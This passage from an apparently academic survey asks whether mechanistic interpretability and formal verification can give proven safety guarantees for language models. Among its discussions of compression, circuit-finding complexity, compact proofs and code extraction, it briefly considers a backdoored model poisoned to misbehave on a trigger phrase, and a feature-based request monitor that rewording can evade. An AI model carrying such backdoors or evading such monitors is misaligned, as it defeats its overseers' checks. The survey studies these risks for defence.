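*Simon on complexity* (2013) raises a second difficulty, which is that Simon's account has trouble with nonlinear causes. Heat flows in proportion to the difference in temperature, so a weak link between two rooms always has a small effect. But a unit in a neural network may output zero until its input crosses a threshold. A weak link to that unit can then have no effect on the output for almost every prompt and a decisive effect for a rare one. An inspector who treated the network as nearly decomposable would ignore such links.

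Simon warned that people might largely fail to observe or understand important systems that lack such a structure. The same bias could affect interpretability research, since researchers are more likely to find and publish circuits for behaviours that can be separated neatly into parts.

### Representation engineering

Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which takes patterns of activity across many neurons as its basic unit. Zou and colleagues borrowed the idea from a debate in neuroscience over whether to explain thought through connections among individual neurons or through the activity of whole populations. The 2025 survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* divides the method into reading a representation and controlling it.

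To read a concept such as truthfulness from a model's activations, researchers give the model many statements and ask how much of the concept each contains. They record the activations and fit a direction that captures the main differences among them. For an activity such as answering honestly, they compare runs in which the model has to do it with runs in which it does not. A new activation's position along the direction serves as a score, and researchers can push the activation along the direction to change the model's behaviour. Zou and colleagues used this approach, without labelled examples, to raise accuracy by 18.1 percentage points over the models' ordinary answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions.

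These are essentially the probes and steering that mechanistic researchers also use, so the two camps differ less in their tools than in what they hope to learn. An honesty score can indicate that a model may be lying, but because it doesn't explain how the model comes to lie, there is little reason to expect it to stay accurate on unfamiliar prompts. Hendrycks and Hiscott reply that safety doesn't require mechanistic understanding, because developers can state a safety objective and measure directly whether the model's representations comply with it. That would be a better kind of test, but an assessor would still have to ask how far its results extend beyond the cases tested.

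High-level descriptions may also work less well for networks than for gases or weather. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that temperature and pressure describe a gas well because its atoms are interchangeable and retain little of their past. Each cell in a brain may be unique and carry traces of its whole history. The units of a trained network also learn different functions from the training data, so an average may hide the units that matter.

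### Compression

Even if large networks contain mechanisms, people may not be able to understand them. Hendrycks and Hiscott observe that the weights of a leading model take up terabytes, while an explanation that someone could hold in mind might be a kilobyte, or about a paragraph, which is a billion times smaller. If the paragraph captured everything the model does, developers could presumably have built a vastly smaller model. The paragraph must therefore leave something out, and Hendrycks and Hiscott expect it to omit unusual cases that no simple rule covers, which are often the dangerous ones.

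*The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) proves that an explanation of a model must be wrong about some input if it is shorter than the shortest program that reproduces the model's behaviour on every input. An explanation that was right about every input would itself be such a program, so it could not be shorter than the shortest one.

The theorem leaves open how large K(f) is, and it may be far smaller than the file of weights. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes "grokking", in which a network memorises its training examples for a long time and then suddenly begins to answer new ones correctly. The network's internal complexity usually falls at that point, as if it had replaced a table of answers with a rule. The theorem also leaves open where an explanation's errors fall. An explanation that is wrong only about how a model discusses medieval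 poetry may still support a claim about how it discusses nerve agents.

How far a skill can be compressed depends on the task. Lillicrap and Kording note that tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found such a list for Go, where any short set of rules leaves out many others that matter. Knowledge of the world is often hard to compress too. People know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them, but nobody could derive these facts from a formula. Researchers can shrink networks that classify photographs only to roughly 100,000 numbers, and even the shrunken versions are unreadable.

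The usual reply is that no one person has to understand the whole explanation. No single engineer understands every part of an airliner, but each team understands its own part and how that part connects to the others. This works only if the system is nearly decomposable, meaning that its parts interact in limited ways. Kästner and Crook add that patterns recur within a network, which reduces the amount to learn, and that an abstract description is often enough. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) makes compression the goal and counts a shorter explanation as better, provided it is still faithful and researchers can assemble it from explanations of the parts.

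Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a network that generalises must contain an explanation that researchers can extract. They distinguish a strong view, that people could understand everything important to a network's behaviour given enough time and good tools, from a weak view, that they could understand most of it. They prove neither. The difference matters for safety assurance because the dangerous cases could all fall in the part that, on the weak view, people could not understand.

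An assessor might be able to leave most of a model's knowledge unexamined and study only how the model uses it. But the rules a model follows in using its knowledge may be as hard to compress as the facts it knows. Whether a chemistry question is dangerous depends on the substance, the quantities, the stated purpose and much else, and a model that judges this well may rely on thousands of small considerations. The compression argument is therefore strongest against claims about a model's judgment in open-ended situations. It also counts against Hendrycks and Hiscott's alternative, since a single honesty direction is a much shorter description than any circuit and presumably misses more unusual cases.

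### The learning rule as the explanation

Lillicrap and Kording think that the compact explanation of a neural network may lie in how it learns rather than in its trained weights. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. After training, it has millions of weights, and someone who can inspect them all still cannot explain how it distinguishes a cat from a dog. They conclude that people currently understand networks best through the architecture, the measure of error and the learning rule, and that neuroscientists should likewise study how the brain learns.

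This explanation is compact only because it leaves out the training data, as Lillicrap and Kording acknowledge. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) asks whether researchers must then include an entire collection of images in their description of vision. It suggests looking for properties that all well-performing sets of weights share, which could give a shorter description. Lillicrap and Kording don't rule out a shorter description. They imagine an intermediate language in which people could write a powerful network without training it.

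The learning rule is of limited use to someone assessing a particular model. Suppose a developer trains two models with identical code, but the second model's data includes a few hundred documents, planted by an attacker, that teach it to misbehave when it reads a certain phrase. The learning rule is the same for both models, so it doesn't explain the difference the assessor needs to find. A theory of training could still guide the search for mechanisms. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) proposes that such a theory could explain how mechanisms form during training and make the assumptions of interpretability research precise, including the assumption that complex computations are built from simpler modules.

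### Computational irreducibility

*The limited upside of interpretability*, an online essay, argues that advanced AI systems acting in the world will probably be computationally irreducible, meaning that no simplified model can predict their future states. The essay uses this idea to explain why astronomers can calculate where the Earth will be in a million years without simulating every moment in between, while ecologists have no such shortcut for predicting what an invasive species will do. It argues that AI systems will probably be irreducible because they have many interacting parts, nonlinear effects and surroundings that nobody can specify in advance. If so, studying the circuits of such a system will not predict its behavior more efficiently than running it in its actual environment.

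The essay accepts that simple models can make reliable predictions about irreducible systems, but only narrow ones. Evolutionary theory, for example, explains why most species produce equal numbers of males and females, but it makes few other predictions this exact. The essay uses the Human Brain Project as a cautionary example. This $1.6 billion attempt to simulate the brain from individual neurons upwards fell far short of its aim.

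Erik, a commenter on the essay, objected that knowledge of fine detail can support broad predictions. Nobody can predict the moves of the chess program AlphaZero without running it, but someone who roughly knows how it works can predict that it will win. Another commenter, Beth, thought the argument would also imply that people can't predict one another, which they do quite well from goals and habits. The essay's author agreed, but replied that it is hard to identify someone's intentions from access to their brain alone. A third commenter objected that predictability is a matter of degree, and that experiments on networks are very reproducible, like those in chemistry, where predictions are fairly strong.

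Cryptographic hash functions illustrate Erik's point. Nobody knows how to predict the output of SHA-256, a standard function for fingerprinting files, without computing it, but the function's design guarantees that the output will be 256 bits long. Most safety claims are similarly broad, in that they concern whether a model will ever do a certain thing and don't require predicting its exact words.

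The comparison with brain research is also less discouraging than it looks, because researchers have far better access to a network than to a brain, as Kästner and Crook note. But Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, find that both fields run into the same bottlenecks when they try to infer mechanisms from what they observe, despite this difference in access.

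The essay's advice to run the system has the same limits as testing. Running a model on one prompt takes little compute, but nobody can run it on every prompt. The essay's argument is stronger against predictions about what happens after the model acts, because even a perfect account of the network would not cover how users, markets or other AI systems react.

### The difficulty of finding circuits

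Circuits might exist and be short enough to understand but still take too long to find. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied this possibility for multilayer perceptrons, which are also a component of transformers. A typical problem gives a network M, one input x and a number u, and asks for a circuit C of at most u neurons that satisfies

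C(x) = M(x)

with all the other neurons switched off. They proved that this problem is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed circuit by running it once, but every known method for finding one can take a time that explodes as the network grows. Trying every possibility is hopeless even in small models, since the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small form about 3 × 10²⁸ different sets of 26.

Finding a circuit that matches the network on every possible input is harder still, because even checking a proposed circuit is then intractable in general. The problem remains hard when the search is limited to shallow networks or small circuits, or when the circuit only has to be close to the smallest. Adolfi and colleagues proved similar results for finding the neurons whose removal or replacement changes an answer.

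These results concern the worst case. If P does not equal NP, as most computer scientists believe, no fast procedure can succeed on every network, including networks built to defeat it. The results don't show that any particular trained network is hard to analyse. Finding the best possible weights for a network is also NP-hard, but developers still train networks because good weights are enough. Adolfi and colleagues allow that real networks may have structure that makes them easier to analyse, though they think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. They also suggest translating some of the problems into a form that existing solvers often handle well in practice.

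Researchers can also look for a circuit that is easier to find than the smallest one. Adolfi and colleagues define a quasi-minimal circuit as one that reproduces the answer and contains at least one neuron known to be essential to it. Researchers can find one by switching off neurons one after another until the answer changes. The last neuron switched off is essential, and the circuit that still included it gave the original answer. This takes at most one run per neuron, but the circuit may include many neurons that do nothing useful. Adolfi and colleagues think this explains why automated tools often find something interesting but give unreliable results. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) presents another fast method, which needs computation that grows roughly with the square of the number of places it examines in the model. It doesn't contradict the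 hardness results, because it isn't guaranteed to find the smallest circuit for every network.

Assurance, however, often depends on the harder problems. A developer who claims to have removed a dangerous ability has to rule out every backup mechanism that could still produce it. Adolfi and colleagues studied the closely related question of whether an answer survives the removal of any group of up to k neurons from a given set. The problem is intractable in general but manageable when the set is small. A computer can try all 67 million combinations of 26 components on one prompt, but 100 components have about 10³⁰ combinations. Developers may therefore have to train networks so that this kind of check is easy, rather than rely on finding a method that works on any network.

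### How much of a network a safety claim needs

Some useful claims about a network require understanding only one of its mechanisms. Kästner and Crook describe CLIP, a model that matches images with text. People could fool it by sticking a label on an object, so that it identified an apple labelled "phone" as a phone. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond to both pictures and written words, which explained the error and made it easy to predict in new images. They didn't have to understand how CLIP recognises trees. But to claim that CLIP has no other weakness of this kind, they would have had to account for the rest of the network.

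Beren, another commenter on *The limited upside of interpretability*, hoped that future systems would have separate modules for planning, judging outcomes and representing the world. Inspectors could then focus on the first two and ignore details of the third, such as how it represents chairs. Today's language models are not designed with this separation. If it arose during training, inspectors would still have to show that no plan forms outside the planning module.

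Researchers may be able to bound the effect of the remaining parts without understanding them. Suppose that a mechanism they understand raises a model's score for refusing a request 5 points above its score for complying, and that everything else in the network can shift the difference by at most 3. The model will then refuse. The inspector needs a proof that the shift never exceeds 3 for any request the claim covers, including untested ones.

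## Can an explanation be turned into a proven bound on behaviour?

If an explanation shows that a model favours refusal by 5 points, and a calculation shows that this margin can shift by at most 3 points, then together they prove that the model will refuse. Researchers have completed proofs of this kind only for very small trained networks.

### Compact proofs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, set out to prove lower bounds on a network's accuracy, the share of inputs it answers correctly. The simplest proof is to run the network on every input and count the right answers. This gives the exact accuracy but takes too long for all but the smallest problems. At the other extreme, proving that the accuracy is at least 0% takes no work. A useful explanation leads to a proof that is much shorter than trying every input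 but still gives a bound well above zero.

A compact proof has two parts. The researchers write a program C that reads a network's weights and returns a number. They then prove, with ordinary mathematics, that for any weights at all

C(weights) ≤ accuracy

Running the program on a particular network completes the proof, whose length is roughly the number of steps the program takes. Since the inequality holds for any weights, a mistaken explanation can only make the program return a low number, not a false guarantee. An assessor could therefore use an explanation from an untrusted source, such as an AI system, as long as the general proof was sound.

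### The largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues tested the idea on small transformers that receive four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and have to output the largest. There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs, few enough that the researchers could try them all and compare the result with shorter proofs. By contrast, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ prompts of 100 tokens. The researchers trained 151 networks from different random starting points, each with one attention head and no MLP. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of inputs.

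All of them work in much the same way. The attention head gives more weight to larger numbers and copies what it attends to into the output. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies the weight it gets by about 3.4, relative to the other numbers. If the input is 7, 12, 39 and 40, about 77% of the attention goes to 40 and nearly all the rest to 39. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

The researchers used this explanation to shorten the proof in stages. Attention takes a weighted average, so a mixture of smaller numbers cannot push the output further towards a wrong answer than the worst of them would alone. For example, if the network is right when the spare places are all 7s and when they are all 12s, it is also right when they are a mix of the two. So it is enough to check combinations of the largest number, the number in the last place (where the network gives its answer) and one other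 number. There are at most 64³, or 262,144, of these.

The researchers make the proofs even shorter by considering only two values at a time. Because the attention a number receives depends almost entirely on its size, they can replace a table of 4,096 attention scores with little more than a list of 64. They also count the network as wrong whenever the second-largest number is too close to the largest.

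| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Proven accuracy, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check three values at a time | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Check two values at a time | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The researchers wrote 102 proof strategies, 100 of them variants of the shortest kind. Proofs that used more of the explanation were shorter but gave looser bounds, because a simplified description leaves out details that affect some answers. Among proofs of the same kind and length, however, bounds tended to be tighter for networks that matched the explanation more closely. For the type of proof with the clearest trend, the closeness of the match accounted for about 40% of the variation in the bound.

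A proven accuracy of 95.3% allows errors on up to 4.7% of inputs, nearly 60 times the true error rate. Testing could support the same bound with far less effort, since 64 random trials without an error would put the error rate below 4.7% with 95% confidence. But the proof gives certainty, and it doesn't depend on test inputs resembling those in use. It bounds the accuracy on each group of inputs separately, so it yields a bound for any other mix of valid inputs.

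Compact proofs can also handle problems with too many possible inputs to test each one. For networks that find the largest of 20 numbers, testing every input would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, which Gross and colleagues estimate is around 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3. The proof that checks three values at a time took less than two minutes and guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4%.

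### Small errors that add up

The main obstacle the researchers found was that small errors accumulate. An explanation never matches a trained network exactly, and the part it misses looks like noise. A proof has to allow for these errors combining in the worst possible way, unless someone can show that they don't.

Suppose a score is the sum of 10,000 contributions and the explanation gets each one wrong by 0.01. If the errors are as likely to be positive as negative, they mostly cancel, and the total error is typically about 1. In the worst case, they all have the same sign and add up to 100. A margin of 5 points covers the typical error but not the worst case. Depth can make the worst case much larger, because if each layer can double an error it receives, 60 layers can multiply it by about 10¹⁸.

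This happened even in the one-layer networks. The attention scores come from multiplying several tables of weights. The error was small when Gross and colleagues multiplied the tables before simplifying the result. But when they simplified each table separately and assumed the errors would combine in the worst possible way, the calculated error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the proven accuracy fell to almost nothing.

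They could avoid this by multiplying the tables out in full, but a compact proof is meant to avoid doing all of the network's calculations. They suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why the errors in a neural network fail to build up. The cancellation may depend on the particular values of millions of weights, in which case checking it would take about as much work as checking the network. They suggest giving up worst-case proof and instead estimating how the errors typically combine.

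### Three explanations of group arithmetic

Compact proofs can also help settle which explanation of a network is right. In mathematics, a group is a set of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the 120 ways of reordering five objects. Several teams have studied networks with one hidden layer that receive two such reorderings and must output the single reordering that has the same effect as doing both in turn.

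In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the network represents each reordering as a matrix, multiplies the two matrices and compares the product with each possible answer. The weights fit this pattern, but the researchers did not explain how the hidden layer could carry out the multiplication. In 2024, Stander and colleagues described a different algorithm in the same kind of network. They found that each neuron treats whole families of reorderings alike, such as all those that move the first object to third place. When the right answer lies outside a neuron's family, the neuron becomes active and lowers the scores of the family's members relative to the rest.

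Later that year, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) argued in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* that both patterns were real and followed from a structure the earlier teams had missed. The neurons' weights come from a small set of points that each reordering shuffles among themselves, such as five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions. If a network followed this design exactly, its scores would have the same pattern for all 14,400 pairs of inputs, so a single run would be enough to check them all.

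Wu and colleagues turned the explanations into proofs in four steps:

1. Use the explanation to build an idealised network that follows it exactly.
2. For each input, calculate the least by which the idealised network's score for the right answer exceeds its score for any other.
3. Calculate the most by which the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the inputs for which the margin is larger than the difference.

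The researchers trained 100 networks on reorderings of five objects. The proof based on Stander's families guaranteed an accuracy of 0% for every network, because the possible difference always exceeded the margin. The proof based on the new explanation guaranteed at least 95% for 45 of the networks and took about a third as long as trying every input. For roughly half of the networks it guaranteed nothing. Examining these failures exposed gaps in the researchers' understanding. Many of the networks departed from the explanation in specific ways, with some lacking neurons for certain pairs of points.

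The usual experiments had not exposed such gaps. Stander and colleagues had supported their account by changing parts of the network and observing the effects. Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on a network that could not have been using the proposed algorithm, and the results still appeared to support that algorithm. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a test of explanations found by other methods. The paper treats a tight bound as a sign that an explanation is accurate and a short proof as a sign that it is simple.

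A poor bound is much weaker evidence against an explanation. Wu and colleagues accept that the families of reorderings capture part of what the network does, and that they may have assumed larger errors than necessary in their proof. Turning an informal explanation into a proof also takes ingenuity. In the networks that find the largest of four numbers, one algebraic refinement raised the accuracy guaranteed by the shortest type of proof from 34.9% to 70.2% without making the proof noticeably longer.

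### Circuits with guarantees

Other researchers have used automated verifiers instead of writing a new proof for each task. A verifier takes a region of inputs, such as every image that differs from a given photograph by at most a small amount per pixel. It works out, layer by layer, a boundary that contains every result the network could produce from that region. If the final boundary excludes the outputs the user wants to rule out, the verifier has proved that no input in the region can produce them. If the boundary includes some of those outputs, they may still be impossible, because the boundary usually also contains results the network can't produce.

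In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) used a verifier to find circuits in small image networks. They joined the full network and a candidate circuit into one larger network with a shared input, then used the verifier to try to prove that the two outputs differ by at most a chosen amount δ for every input in a region. Starting from the whole network, they removed one component at a time and kept each removal only if the proof still succeeded.

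When the same search checked only sample images, the circuits it found stayed within δ across the whole region in only 9.5% to 46.5% of cases, depending on the set of images. The proven circuits did so every time, by construction, and were only slightly larger. But on one standard collection of small photographs, each proven circuit took about 50 minutes to find, compared with a quarter of a second for a sample-based one.

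A circuit's score depends on what replaces the components outside it, so Hadad and colleagues also required the circuit to keep its output for every combination of replacement values that the network could produce from a region of inputs. Circuits found by replacing those components with zeros or averages met this requirement in only about a third to two-thirds of cases.

Removing components one at a time can also leave behind two that cancel each other out. Hadad and colleagues proved that this cannot happen if the circuit has to keep working when both the input and the replacement values change, under certain conditions on the regions over which they vary. Then adding components never breaks a working circuit, and the search ends with a circuit that would break if any group of components were removed.

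These guarantees are about whether the circuit agrees with the network. If the network mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign, a circuit that matches it perfectly will make the same mistake. The guarantees also cover only inputs close to the chosen images, and today's verifiers cannot handle the largest models.

*Certified Circuits* works with larger networks, including GPT-2 small, but guarantees something different, namely that the circuit would stay the same if the researchers had used slightly different examples to find it. The method draws 1,000 random subsets of the examples, leaving out each example with a probability of 60%, and uses each subset to search for a circuit. A component enters the certified circuit only if it appears in more than 95% of these circuits. The method can also leave a component undecided.

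Any one example is absent from 60% of the selections, so changing it can affect at most 40% of the searches. A component that appeared in more than 95% of the searches would still appear in more than 55%, so the majority verdict cannot change. Two changes could affect up to 64% of the searches, which is enough to change the verdict. With these settings, the default for image networks, the certificate therefore covers adding, removing or replacing only one example, with 99.9% confidence. With larger collections of examples, certificates can cover up to 59 changes.

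The certified circuits were often smaller and scored higher than ordinary ones. In completing sentences about Mary and John, they matched the accuracy of ordinary circuits with 58% fewer connections. On a set of unusually difficult photographs, they identified 94% of objects correctly, compared with 60% for ordinary circuits and 7% for the full network.

If the network is right 7% of the time and the circuit 94%, the circuit does not explain what the network does with those images. The measure tests each circuit only on pictures of its own object, so a "crocodile" circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would score 100%. The certificate does show that a circuit isn't an accident of one example, which is an improvement on most published circuits. But it places no bound on the network's behaviour, and *Certified Circuits* warns that readers could mistake such circuits for complete accounts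 of a model.

### Guarantees for replacement models

In September 2026, Ladner and Althoff applied verifiers to the SAEs and transcoders from which researchers read a language model's features. They call a transcoder T δ-equivalent to the MLP it replaces, over a set H of activations, if

‖MLP(h) − T(h)‖∞ ≤ δ for every h in H

which means that no single number in the two outputs differs by more than δ. For an SAE, the condition is that every number in the rebuilt activation lies within δ of the original. The set H represents variations on one sentence, such as those made by replacing words with synonyms. It also includes the activations in between, which may not correspond to any sentence that someone could type.

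The researchers first examined how much rewording a prompt changes the features. They took the 20 most active features before and after the rewording, and divided the number of features on both lists by the number on at least one. This gives 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists with nothing in common. They tested five families of open models and reported the overlap at the layer where it was lowest. Replacing one word with a dictionary synonym reduced the overlap to between 0.27 and 0.70, depending on the model and the type of replacement network. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, the overlap fell to between 0.05 and 0.38, and at 0.05 only about two of the original 20 features remain on the list.

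An auditor who blocks requests based on such features could therefore miss a dangerous request. Ladner and Althoff give the example of a request to explain how someone could culture a sample with laboratory equipment bought online. Four of the eight most active features in Google's Gemma 2 concerned biology. The researchers searched the set of activations around the sentence and found a point where none of those four remained in the top eight. They found this point by calculation, so it doesn't prove that a user could find words with the same effect.

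For GPT-2, the verifier proved a value of δ at every layer, but the values were large, especially in later layers. Direct searches for bad cases also found larger errors in later layers, so the looseness of the verifier doesn't explain the pattern. Ladner and Althoff then retrained an SAE for the middle of the network, penalising the size of the error that the verifier could not rule out. This reduced the proven bound by about 90%. The retrained SAE also used only about 14 features at a time on average, 81% fewer than before.

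The gain for an auditor was much smaller. Even after retraining, only two or three of the 20 most active features were guaranteed to stay in the top 20 throughout the set. The true number may be higher, because the verifier has to assume the worst case.

The instability may also come from the language model rather than the SAE. When the researchers replaced a single word in a sentence with a synonym, GPT-2's prediction of the next word changed 21% of the time. If a model's computation changes with the wording, a faithful description of that computation has to change too. Some of these changes may be appropriate, because a dictionary synonym doesn't always preserve a sentence's meaning.

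All of these guarantees apply to one layer at a time. To cover a whole model, one would have to prove for each block that everything it can produce lies within the set of inputs already checked for the next. The sets that Ladner and Althoff could verify were too small for this, by a factor of about five for the SAE at layer 6 of GPT-2. They also acknowledge that closeness doesn't make an SAE's list of features complete.

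### What a guarantee about a leading model would need

The largest language models have over a thousand times as many weights as GPT-2 small. Gross and colleagues call it an open question whether compact proofs can work for larger models, and think the answer depends largely on whether researchers can understand those models in enough detail. They also point out that engineers have formally verified very few large software projects, none of them comparable to a large transformer.

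A guarantee about behaviour would need several results that nobody has yet combined. Researchers would have to prove that a readable replacement stays close to the model through every layer, for all the prompts the claim covers. They would then have to prove that the replacement avoids forbidden outputs by a wide enough margin to absorb the remaining difference between it and the model. They would also have to define forbidden outputs mathematically, and nobody has a formal definition of harm. The right answer is easy to define for a model that picks the largest of four numbers, but even there the best of the shorter proofs left room for errors on nearly 5% of inputs.

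More computing power and better explanations cannot make a false claim provable. No proof can show that replacing a word with a synonym never changes GPT-2's prediction, because it often does. Similarly, if even one prompt can trick a model into helping a poisoner, nobody can prove that the model always refuses. Developers could instead try to prove that such prompts are rare, but they would have to specify how often each kind of prompt occurs.

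Ladner and Althoff therefore suggest retraining parts of the language model as well as its SAEs until the model is stable enough to verify. They leave open whether developers can do this without making the model less capable.

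## Could the learned algorithm be rewritten as code and verified?

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose replacing a trained network with verified code, rather than retraining the network until a verifier can handle it. Once the network had learned a skill, AI tools would extract the algorithm it had learned and rewrite it as ordinary code. Only the code would be deployed, after a proof that it meets a formal specification, which is a mathematical statement of what the code must and must not do.

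### Learning with a network, running something else

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that networks are useful because of how they learn. Training can improve a network step by step, but nothing comparable guides a search through all possible Python programs. Once trained, a network is just one way of carrying out a computation, and they expect ordinary software to do it equally fast. They consider the insides of language models too messy to verify directly.

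Tegmark and Omohundro divide the work into four steps: discovering the algorithm, writing the specification, writing the code and proving that the code meets the specification. Neural networks are already better than human programmers at discovering algorithms for tasks such as translation. People would keep control of the specification, and AI systems would write the code and the proof. A language model might be able to write what it has learned as code unaided, but Tegmark and Omohundro worry that only a model with roughly human-level general intelligence could do this, which may be too late. They therefore want a separate AI system to extract the algorithm from the network's weights.

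As with compact proofs, nobody has to trust the explanation, and here nobody has to trust the network either. If a mistake in the extraction makes the code violate the specification, no valid proof exists and the code never runs. If the code still meets the specification, it has the proven property, though it may be less useful than the network. Nobody has to trust the AI that writes the proof either, because proofs are much easier to check than to find. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a proof checker only 300 lines long. People still have to trust the checker, the hardware and above all the specification, since the code could inherit any harmful behaviour from the network that the specification doesn't forbid.

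Tegmark and Omohundro call this the only path to controllable AI. They reason that computers have finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it. But the shortest proof of a true property may be as long as a check of every state, so failing to find a proof doesn't show that a flaw exists.

### From small networks to Python

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, a team that included Tegmark, tested the extraction step on recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads a list one item at a time and keeps a running memory, h, in the form of a few numbers:

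hᵢ = f(hᵢ₋₁, xᵢ)

yᵢ = g(hᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the current item, yᵢ is the output, and f and g are small networks. The researchers' automated method, MIPS, has four stages:

1. Find the smallest network that does the task without error on 65,536 test examples.
2. Rewrite its weights in a simpler form that gives the same outputs.
3. Collect the values of h, which often fall into tight clusters, and label each cluster with bits or whole numbers.
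4. Tabulate how the labels change with each input, and search for a short formula that fits the table.

In a network that had learned to add binary numbers, the values of h formed four clusters, which stood for the four combinations of an output digit and a carry. MIPS turned this into the column addition that children learn at school. The output digit is 1 if an odd number of the two input digits and the carry are 1, and the new carry is 1 if at least two of them are. Michaud and colleagues then wrote a proof by hand, in a programming language with a built-in verifier, that the code adds any two binary numbers correctly. Such a proof can be short because every column obeys the rule

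carry + digit 1 + digit 2 = output + 2 × new carry

There are only eight cases to check. If the rule holds in every column, the total is right for numbers of any length, which testing could never establish.

MIPS solved 32 of the 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, given examples of each task and three attempts to write a program, solved 30 but failed on 13 that MIPS solved. MIPS failed mainly for two reasons. Sometimes the network's memory was so noisy that the table contained a few wrong entries and no simple formula fitted it. In other cases, such as finding the most common digit so far, the network stored continuous quantities, which no finite table could capture. Small changes to a task could also make MIPS fail. For example, it extracted binary addition but not addition in any base from 3 to 7.

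The researchers had already dropped every task their networks could not learn perfectly, so the success rate of about half applies only to tiny networks that made no mistakes on the test examples.

### Extraction from transformers

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) studied small GPT-2-style transformers. They proved that such a network can be translated exactly into a program in a simple language for operations on sequences, provided that its normalisation steps, which rescale the activations, can be replaced with linear ones. But the program grows exponentially with the number of layers. The program for a four-layer network that finds the most frequent character in a string had 16,201,616 lines. The researchers then removed whatever had little effect on the answers, which left three lines that count the characters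 and choose the most common one.

The researchers trained the networks on short inputs and tested them on inputs up to three times as long. On algorithmic tasks such as sorting and copying, they could extract programs from the networks that handled the longer inputs, but not from the others. They also trained networks to recognise formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules, such as correctly nested brackets. Networks handled longer strings in 14 of these languages, and extraction worked for nine.

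Huang and colleagues counted a program as a success if it matched the network on at least 90% of inputs. That threshold is far too low for a proof about the network, but the mismatch matters less if the program replaces the network and someone verifies the program against the task. A more serious problem is that they got no program from the networks that failed on longer inputs. Those networks may rely on a mix of rules of thumb, and developers would have the most reason to replace networks like that.

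One way to make extraction easier is to design the transformer for it. In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) built a transformer in which each part reads only a few values and does one simple operation. The Python programs extracted from it were perfect on most of the tasks taken from the MIPS benchmark, and the method also handled continuous quantities, such as the height of a falling object. The method doesn't help with models that developers have already trained in the usual way.

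The largest model that researchers have partly rewritten as readable code is a Llama model with 3 billion weights. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) gave a language model summaries of which words each attention head attends to, and asked it to write a Python function that predicts this from the text alone. The 1,664 functions, for the Llama model and three others, cost about $150 to generate. In the Llama model, the best functions overlapped with the real attention patterns by 79% on average. When the researchers replaced a quarter of the heads' patterns with functions in three of the four models, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by at least 16%.

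The functions determine only which tokens a head reads. The original weights still determine what information it passes on, and all the MLPs remain ordinary networks. Some of the replaced heads also did very little: in one model, replacing up to about a quarter of the heads with functions worked no better than deleting those heads. These methods have turned complete networks of at most four layers into readable programs.

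*BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) reports "certified" extraction from a Llama model of the same size, but the method copies the weights into a new format, and its certificates cover only the prompts tested. Any network is already a program in this sense, with billions of unexplained constants. A proof is feasible only if the code has a structure that the proof can use, as the addition program does.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

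In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including Russell, Tegmark and Omohundro, describe a broader family of approaches based on proof. Each approach has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification or bounds the probability that it doesn't. For a self-driving car, the world model would cover the road, the sensors and other drivers, and the specification might forbid collisions.

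The guarantee is only as reliable as the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple case in which the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step. A system proven safe for n steps is then safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million and the system takes a million steps, the guaranteed probability of safety is only about 37%.

Interpretability is optional in this framework, because the AI system can remain a black box if a verifier checks its outputs before they take effect. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that interpretability tools could turn networks into verifiable code, and they cite MIPS as an example. They also mention extracting a readable policy, meaning the system's rule for choosing actions, and proving directly that it is safe. The compact proofs of Gross and colleagues are similar, but they keep the network. Proving the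 policy safe would avoid the need for a separate world model, but the policy may be much more complicated than the world it acts in. The rules of chess, for example, are far simpler than a program that plays chess well. Dalrymple and colleagues leave open whether the policy or the world model is easier to make interpretable in a given domain, but they conclude that interpretability alone doesn't provide the strong assurance that formal verification can.

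### Knowledge that has no short program

Unlike addition, much of what language models learn may have no short program, as the compression argument suggests. Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model could be written as a simple program, because its training data are so varied, but they think the model might contain readable sub-programs for particular tasks.

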